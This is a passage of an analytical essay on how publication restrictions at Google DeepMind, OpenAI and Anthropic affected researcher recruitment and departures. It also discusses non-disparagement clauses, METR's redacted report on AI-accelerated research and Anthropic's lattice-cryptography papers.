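Any harm to recruitment is more likely to appear among people who study the effects of AI and its dangers. They are a small part of the staff, and Brundage, Kokotajlo and Cunningham could all find work outside where they could publish. The people OpenAI dismissed in 2026 came from this group. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni at Apollo Research, where he was a founding member. Candidates with such backgrounds have friends at OpenAI who will tell them what happened. The company's headcount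 will not show whether some of them now choose other employers.

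## Google DeepMind's publication rules

Google DeepMind recruited academics for about a decade by letting them publish, then tightened its rules while rivals were trying to hire its researchers. This is the closest case to a before-and-after test of how publishing restrictions affect a lab's staff. DeepMind's motive was mainly commercial, so its researchers had no safety reason to accept the change.

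### Academia inside a company

Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*, a former employee told Smith (2023) that the lab "bought academia". It hired professors and graduates who would otherwise have stayed in universities, at first on the understanding that they would only do research. In 2022 DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, more than Microsoft or Stanford. In *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, Kahn (2026) remembers the lab boasting that nobody ever left.

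DeepMind sometimes weighed the danger of publishing. In early 2022 its researchers found that the industry was training its most advanced models inefficiently and could get more capable ones from the same computing power. Hassabis told TIME in a January 2023 interview that an internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing this work, called Chinchilla, would help less scrupulous firms release powerful models without safeguards. The lab published it anyway, partly because "we weren't the only people to know". Joliot's team had reasoned similarly about publishing its neutron research in 1939.

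In the same interview Hassabis complained about "freeloaders", who read everyone else's research and contribute none. He said they included nation states, which he declined to name, and suggested that the industry might soon have to stop publishing openly. His complaint mixed security and commercial motives, since freeloaders may be hostile states or competing companies.

### How the rules tightened

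Google had begun to restrict papers by early 2023. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* describes a new policy that let Google's researchers release a paper only after the company had a chance to use the findings in its products. Google adopted the policy partly because it worried that its own papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. In April 2023 Google merged its other main AI group, Google Brain, into DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the merger would speed up the company's progress in AI.

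On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made its publication rules much stricter. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of the newspaper's story, researchers now needed several approvals before publishing, and strategically sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers outright, including ones that revealed sensitive information about Google's Gemini models or showed them doing worse than competitors.

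DeepMind also held back research on flaws in other companies' models, including OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily reports that DeepMind did not want to seem hostile. A lab could have a safety reason for delaying such a paper, since an attacker might exploit the flaw before the other company repaired it, but hiding evidence that Gemini performs badly protects only Google.

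DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. According to one summary, it also mentioned balancing research against strategic and competitive interests, which nearly confirms the commercial motive. None of these reports mentions a danger to the public. DeepMind published in 2022 after considering such a danger, but withheld papers in 2025 to protect a product.

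### What staff said

The *Financial Times*'s sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). One said that being unable to publish would end a researcher's career. Some said they had left directly because of the rules, and a former scientist thought the company now cared more about its products than about research for the public good. The claim about careers is probably too strong for people who move to another AI lab, since those labs kept hiring DeepMind's staff eagerly. It is more plausible for someone who hopes to return to a university.

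The best evidence comes from a named researcher, Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can fool or exploit machine-learning systems. In March 2025 he announced that he was leaving after seven years. He wrote in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that getting papers approved had become much harder "over the past several years", and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He thought that research on security flaws should be open by default and that papers should not read like press releases or legal briefs. He blamed DeepMind's leaders, not his immediate managers.

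Carlini's papers expose weaknesses in AI models, the kind of result the reported rules suppressed most firmly. Like Miles Brundage and Tom Cunningham at OpenAI, he had more to lose from review than most of his colleagues. Carlini acknowledged that few people were in a position to leave an excellent job over what he called "mildly annoying", so other researchers may have shared his complaint and stayed.

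### Zeki's count of arrivals and departures

In August 2026 the British firm Zeki Data analysed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Zeki used public information and left out managers, interns, and non-technical staff such as salespeople. It may have undercounted because some people do not make their jobs public.

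Zeki's main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people who join a lab for each one who leaves. The table lists this ratio alongside the average growth in each lab's research and engineering staff since 2022, where Nolan reports it.

| Lab | Period | Arrivals per departure | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | about 12 | 27% |
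| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | about 2 | 27% |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 | – |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 | 97% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 | 152% |

DeepMind's share of all research and advanced-engineering hires in its home region of Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. This was the steepest drop Zeki found for a major lab in any region. Anthropic and the Paris start-up Mistral gained most from it. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

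Despite these large changes, DeepMind is still growing, since it hires two people for each one it loses. The ratio also depends on both hiring and departures. If DeepMind had halved its hiring while its departures tripled, the ratio would have fallen from 12 to 2, and the slower hiring might have had nothing to do with how attractive the lab was.

The ratio of hires to departures favours labs that grow fast. If OpenAI grew in 2025 at its average rate, a ratio of 5.7 means that for every 100 researchers and engineers it had in January, it hired about 118 during the year and lost about 21. A slower-growing lab that hired 30 and lost 15 for every 100 would have a ratio of only 2, even though it kept more of its people.

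The regional share has a similar weakness. DeepMind's share could have fallen from 49% to 18.6% even if it hired as many people as before, provided total hiring in the region had grown 2.6-fold. Some growth is likely, because well-funded rivals were expanding there.

Zeki's starting ratio of 12 may also be unusually high, because Google merged Brain into DeepMind in the second quarter of 2023 and Zeki may have counted Brain's staff as new arrivals. The final figure comes from a quarter that had not yet ended.

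### When the fall happened

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's losses coincided with its tighter publication rules. He said his researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. But the published ratios for DeepMind cover only two quarters, more than three years apart, with the April 2025 report roughly in the middle, so they cannot show whether the ratio fell before or after the rules changed.

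Other evidence suggests that part of it came before. Smith counted 16 former DeepMind staff who started companies in the year to November 2023, against seven in the year before. Sid Jayakumar, who had spent seven years at the lab, said morale had dropped among people doing basic research because the work they had been hired for was no longer the priority. Those departures came after Google's first restrictions on papers, so they could still have been related to publishing, but nobody Smith interviewed gave that as a reason. Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of Mistral, said he had left because DeepMind was "not innovative enough".

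However, some of the reversal may be recent. *The state of AI talent in 2025* (Spanz, 2025) summarises Zeki's own June 2025 report, which states in its list of corporate winners and losers that Google "leverages talent for LLM dominance". Zeki evidently still saw Google as a winner two months after the *Financial Times* story, though the report's data may have been older.

DeepMind's non-compete clauses can also make it harder to tell when a researcher resigned. HR Grapevine (2025) reports that the lab often enforced clauses that kept former staff from working for a rival for up to 12 months, and typically went on paying their salaries during that period. A researcher who resigned over the publication rules in April 2025 might not have started at a competitor until the following spring. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reports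 that Google told Business Insider it used the clauses "selectively to protect our legitimate interests".

### Money, chips and product work

Staff gave many reasons for leaving that were unrelated to publishing. Employees who spoke to Nolan (2026) for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* mentioned aggressive offers from cash-rich rivals and a rush to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. Google responded with retention bonuses and, Kahn reports, stock awards that researchers could cash in sooner than usual. Kahn doubted that money explained every departure. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and Kahn thought he must have seen a better scientific opportunity there.

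Researchers also complained about access to computing power. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites CNBC's report that many researchers could not get enough of Google's own AI chips while Google sold the same chips to competitors such as Anthropic. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* reports 82% growth in the cloud business in a quarter. In May 2026, before the summer's best-known departures, Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* described researchers queueing for computing power.

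Google's models had also fallen behind its competitors'. Gemini 3 beat all its rivals in late 2025, but Gemini 3.5 Pro then missed three release dates, and one engineer told Nolan they had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time. In late October 2026 Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first. If frustration at being behind drove people out, departures should slow after that, even though DeepMind has not loosened its publication rules.

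The publishing restrictions came with a broader change in the work. "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," a former engineer told Nolan, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." ITdaily reports that teams working on Gemini got more resources than research teams. A researcher who stopped publishing because her project had lost its computing time would feel much the same loss as one whose paper a reviewer had blocked, but looser publication rules would not bring her back.

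The AlphaFold2 paper listed 29 authors, 13 of whom have left since it appeared. The embargo targeted generative AI, so it was probably not the main problem for people studying proteins. Google had moved most of the authors to other projects in the year before July 2026, many of them connected with Gemini. Reassignment is a simpler explanation for the departures.

Language-model researchers, whom the embargo affected most, made up 19.2% of the people who left in the last year and 15.6% of those who joined. If DeepMind hired about two people for each one who left, it gained roughly 31 of them for every 19 it lost, which contradicts Zeki's description of a net loss. Their slightly higher share among leavers is equally consistent with the rules driving some of them out and with rivals paying most for their skills.

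### The other promise

DeepMind had attracted people with promises about ethics as well as publishing. When Hassabis sold the company in 2014, he turned down a larger offer from Facebook, partly because Google accepted DeepMind's ethical red lines. In February 2025, Google removed a public commitment not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaches international norms. Two months later, the *Financial Times* reported DeepMind's new publication rules. Researchers who felt betrayed could have been reacting to either change.

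In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and about 600 employees signed a letter against the deal. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he first campaigned against Google's cloud contracts with US homeland security agencies, then tried to stop the company from accepting a military deal without ethical limits. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori joined in 2023 because she saw DeepMind as "a dream company" where she could work beside real scientists, and resigned in October over Google's military contracts.

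In May, DeepMind staff in London voted on whether to seek union recognition in order to end the military's use of Google's AI. Fortune (2026) reports that 98% voted in favour, though only union members took part. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and instead offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

### Leaving for other secretive labs

The right to publish was probably not the main reason people left DeepMind, judging by where they went. At least 39% of its recent leavers went to OpenAI or Anthropic, which both withhold the methods they use to build their best models. Others started companies, such as David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo and whose new firm raised $1.1 billion. Investors who put in that much money usually want a product and have no particular reason to favour open papers.

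Researchers' destinations are weaker evidence than they seem, because labs differ in what they withhold. Carlini joined Anthropic after concluding that it agreed with him that security research should be public, although it kept its model-building private. A safety researcher could gain more freedom to publish from such a move, but an expert in training methods would gain little. Both could take university posts, but few universities can offer the computing power that either would want.

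The Next Web quotes Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI firm Iris.ai, urging Europe's smaller research groups to gain ground by staying open as DeepMind became less open. Zeki's regional figures barely support this, because the two main gainers were Anthropic and Mistral, whose founders came from DeepMind and Meta. The figures don't show whether Mistral's recruits joined for its openness, for shares or to work in Paris.

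Some researchers probably left DeepMind directly because of the rules, chiefly those who, like Carlini, work on flaws that the public needs to know about. The rules may also have made other offers harder to resist. In 2023 an investor told Smith that recruiters were offering DeepMind researchers salaries of $700,000 or $800,000. Near-academic freedom gave researchers a reason to turn that down. Without it, DeepMind had to compete on pay, chips and products, where its rivals were strong. If researchers left because of the offer and the loss of freedom together, it makes little sense to ask what share of the departures the rules caused.

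### The lifetime ban on criticism

In November 2026 DeepMind employees petitioned their managers to remove a different restriction, the lifetime non-disparagement clause in their contracts, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which draws on a *Washington Post* report. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee said that staff speaking out was often the only way the public learned about the harm AI was doing.

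Google promised not to enforce the clause against staff who left, and said it had always encouraged "an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". It had begun dropping the clause from new contracts but had not changed existing ones. One employee thought that if Google could not enforce the clause, its only purpose was "to basically intimidate people". OpenAI had gone further in 2024 by releasing former staff from a similar clause, whereas a later Google executive could withdraw Google's promise.

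The clause is hard to defend as a safety measure. Confidentiality terms can already cover dangerous technical details, so all a ban on criticism additionally restricts is opinions and facts that are not secret. Staff could face limits on what they said inside the company too. Liguori told Breese that when she posted news articles about Google's contract with Israel on internal channels, the company deleted any that contained the word "genocide", citing a policy against aggressive language.

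The clause also makes it harder to learn why people left. Most of those who gave their reasons to the *Financial Times* or Nolan did so anonymously. Jumper and Noam Shazeer, a leader of the Gemini project who moved to OpenAI in the same week, had given no public reason when Kahn wrote about them. Carlini published his reasons but kept the details of his complaints inside Google, because he saw no strong public interest in them. Complaints about publishing may therefore be more common than they appear from public accounts. But the clause would equally have discouraged complaints about managers, chips or the Pentagon, so the silence of those who left is not evidence for any one explanation.

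## Anthropic's limits on publishing capabilities research

DeepMind imposed its rules on people it had hired by promising they could publish. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI researchers, told recruits early on that some of their work would stay secret and cited safety as the reason.

### What Anthropic said in 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which the company posted that March to explain its strategy, divides its research into three kinds:

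- Capabilities research makes models better at tasks of any sort, for instance by making them more efficient to train.
- Alignment capabilities research develops ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers against a written list of principles.
- Alignment science tests whether those methods work and whether they will still work on stronger models. It includes interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing.

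Anthropic wrote that it generally keeps capabilities research unpublished "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It described the research it does publish as a steady stream of safety work for the whole field. It did not explain who decides what to publish, what exceptions it allows, or which employees may see unpublished results.

Alignment capabilities research is hard to separate from capabilities research. Anthropic acknowledged that alignment techniques are often economically valuable, and that people in AI safety still argue over whether one of them, training a model on human ratings of its answers, was "really" safety research. It also named Constitutional AI as an early case of AI helping speed up AI development, because the method needs less human feedback. So Anthropic publishes some work that makes models more useful to their makers, and its rule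 only partly slows the spread of training methods.

Anthropic also promised to be careful about demonstrating its best models' capabilities, even outside of papers. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude only once publicly available models had nearly caught up. Delaying the release meant giving up sales, so it is better evidence of a safety motive than the publication rule, which helps a lab keep its lead.

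Anthropic has since begun publishing risk reports and a list of safety goals. It says it made the goals public because a public commitment forces its own departments to cooperate and because other developers may copy the practices. It doesn't want its training methods to spread, since other developers may copy those too.

### Why the rule may suit recruits

A researcher who thinks AI is advancing too fast has a reason to want limits on publishing capabilities research, as the physicists around Szilard wanted secrecy in their own field. Safety researchers lose little, since most of their work is the kind Anthropic publishes. Nicholas Carlini moved to Anthropic from DeepMind because he thought it shared his view that security research should be public. Researchers who improve training give up the most, and they knew the terms when they applied. Nobody who joined Anthropic after March 2023 could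 complain, as OpenAI's early staff could, that the founders had privately planned to become less open.

The hiring figures fit this account. According to Nolan, 22 researchers and engineers joined Anthropic in 2025 for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI. But the figures have at least three other explanations.

One explanation is the rush for shares that DeepMind staff described. Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that by early November 2026 Anthropic was preparing what could be the biggest stock market listing ever. Fast growth also makes the ratio look better. When a company more than doubles its research staff each year, most of its researchers are newcomers who have had little time to tire of it and whose shares vest only after six months. Anthropic's models are also among the strongest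 in the world, so its researchers can work with systems that nobody outside has.

If the publication rule attracts people, Anthropic should recruit safety researchers, who can still publish, more successfully than training specialists, who cannot. Zeki's published figures for Anthropic do not separate the two groups, so they cannot be used to test this. OpenAI has also grown very quickly while keeping its training methods secret, partly for openly commercial reasons, so researchers evidently do not need a safety reason to accept such a rule.

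### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The best-known account by someone who left comes from Jacob Coxon, who worked on research that Anthropic keeps secret. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he had been on the pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that the labs were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that can improve itself, and did not object to limits on publishing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he called on other staff to rethink their work.

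Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years in total, only four months of it at Anthropic. He told a reporter for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by talking up the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing on.

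Curi reported that several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns in public. According to OECD's AI-generated summary *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), one was the head of Anthropic's alignment work, who admitted that the company has no clear solution for aligning such powerful systems with human values. Curi mentions no penalty for any of them. Anthropic seems to restrict the publication of technical results but not opinions about the company, whereas OpenAI and Google had both written bans on criticism into their contracts.

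Coxon's case suggests a weakness in recruiting people through a shared aim. Someone who accepts secrecy because it should slow a dangerous race will also judge the company by whether it is racing, and may leave if it is, even if the terms on publication stay as promised. One resignation cannot show how common this is, but Anthropic's low rate of departures suggests that it was rare, at least in 2025.

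### The charge that safety language protects a lead

A company that cared only about profit might write much the same rule, to keep its training methods from competitors while publishing safety research that impresses recruits and regulators. Critics have therefore looked at Anthropic's incentives as much as at its reasons for the rule.

In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 statement, Matuschak objected that the statement never discusses the incentives of founders, funders or staff, who all stand to gain by going faster. He thought that if Anthropic expected to resist that pressure, it needed to explain how. In an online discussion of the same statement, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front, so that its safety research would be relevant, but not at the very front, where it would speed up the race. The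 commenter was already unsure whether releasing Claude fit that plan.

A longer criticism, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change. The criticism advises prospective employees to treat Anthropic as a normal lab in a race. Much of this rests on what people understood from conversations years ago, which is hard to check. If the criticism is right, though, Anthropic kept its rule about papers but dropped its restraint on releasing models, which was the one that cost it money.

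### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Anthropic's redactions from METR's November 2026 study of its research speed-up are the clearest case of the company applying the reason it gave in 2023 to a particular document. Anthropic invited METR to do the study, which took about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and drew on interviews and internal data on training, computing power, unreleased models' test scores, and forecasts for a future model. METR had no obligation to be favorable, since it takes no payment from the companies, though they give it access to models.

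METR could publish its broad conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them to avoid speeding up other developers. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered, so METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR could still publish its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had probably caused most of the gain. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

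Redactions had mattered less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of four companies, said that apart from the exceptions it noted, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company had asked for no specific redactions that needed comment, although the risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence. The change does not necessarily mean that Anthropic had become more secretive, because a study of why a lab's research is speeding up has to deal with its training methods, which the 2023 rule covers.

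A difference between two versions of Anthropic's August risk report is harder to defend. Brinsa, a consultant, compares them in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic suspected that this figure was too high, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

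Safety does not explain the omission, which may have been careless summarising. The missing sentence would not help a rival train a better model. At most it would show that AI-assisted research pays off, which was already clear from the public version. But the sentence mattered to anyone asking whether Anthropic had reached its own safety policy's threshold for faster progress. METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

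In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the study at all. He wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get a report. He also suggested that Congress subpoena the full version, which would let someone outside the company test the case for secrecy without giving the evidence to rivals. Brinsa complained that the public had received a conclusion without the evidence for it.

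Neither a safety motive nor a commercial one fits all the facts neatly. In September Dario Amodei had publicly urged the industry to slow down, and the pages his company removed presumably contained the strongest evidence for his argument. Anthropic would have published them if it had only wanted to win that argument, but it also let METR in, which it could have declined to do if it had only wanted to protect its business before a stock market listing.

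### The lattice papers

By contrast, on 30 November Anthropic chose to publish some of the most striking results its models had produced, in four papers on lattice cryptography. This type of cryptography protects data with mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Governments and companies are adopting it because they expect future quantum computers to break older codes such as RSA.

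The main result was a quantum attack on the kind of lattice behind two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The number of operations it needs depends on n, the size of each structured block in the cipher, and k, the number of blocks. For a fixed k, that number grows roughly like n raised to the power log n. Leaving out constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises it from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, whereas 2ⁿ would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Larger blocks therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed. But the standards keep n at 256 and increase security by adding blocks, and the constants are enormous. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group estimated that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still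 infeasible in practice.

Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, before publication, as Otto reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026). Some of the cryptographers belonged to a 21-person review group from universities and industry. Academic authors in the 1980s had sent their papers to the NSA on similar terms, but Anthropic chose most of its own reviewers.

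The two weeks of confidentiality went badly. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026) summarises an account by Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation. Anthropic moved the release from 25 to 27 November because of Thanksgiving, and then to the 30th. Meanwhile word got out, which Drake blamed on there being too many reviewers and on their using Slack instead of an encrypted channel. Otto's *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (2026) reports that the review group announced itself that weekend amid online speculation that a lab had broken the internet's encryption, though there was no public evidence of a practical break. Drake still thought the review had done more good than harm, and its organisers hope to turn the group into an independent nonprofit.

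The cryptographers welcomed the papers. They said the other results strengthened the case for a slower type of lattice cipher, which gives users an alternative. They expected the attack to improve soon, so publication carries some risk, but they advised continuing the switch to the new standards because a quantum computer could break today's codes far more easily. They also asked AI labs to share their failed attempts, which systems had withstood attack and how much effort the labs had spent. Drake said Anthropic had sent reviewers about 26 results. The four papers may combine many of these, so the smaller number does not show that Anthropic held any back.

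Publishing also benefited Anthropic because the results, which came from unreleased Claude models, advertised what those models can do without revealing how Anthropic trained them. In July it had done the same with an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, noting in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that the attack affected no system in use. Such work gives staff something impressive to publish, but it is in tension with the company's 2023 promise to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities.

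Anthropic withheld other findings that do affect codes in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the US government's 2 December warning referred to weaknesses each company had found separately while testing unreleased models. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the companies named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses. They had consulted officials on "what to disclose and when".

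The commercial explanation is weak here, because a flaw in a cipher would not help a competitor train a model. Outsiders cannot check the danger, but they can see that both companies now plan to change their own encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Two labs found such weaknesses independently, so a third may well do so, and secrecy probably does little more than give time for repairs. Until the repairs are done, the researchers involved will have no published paper on the work.
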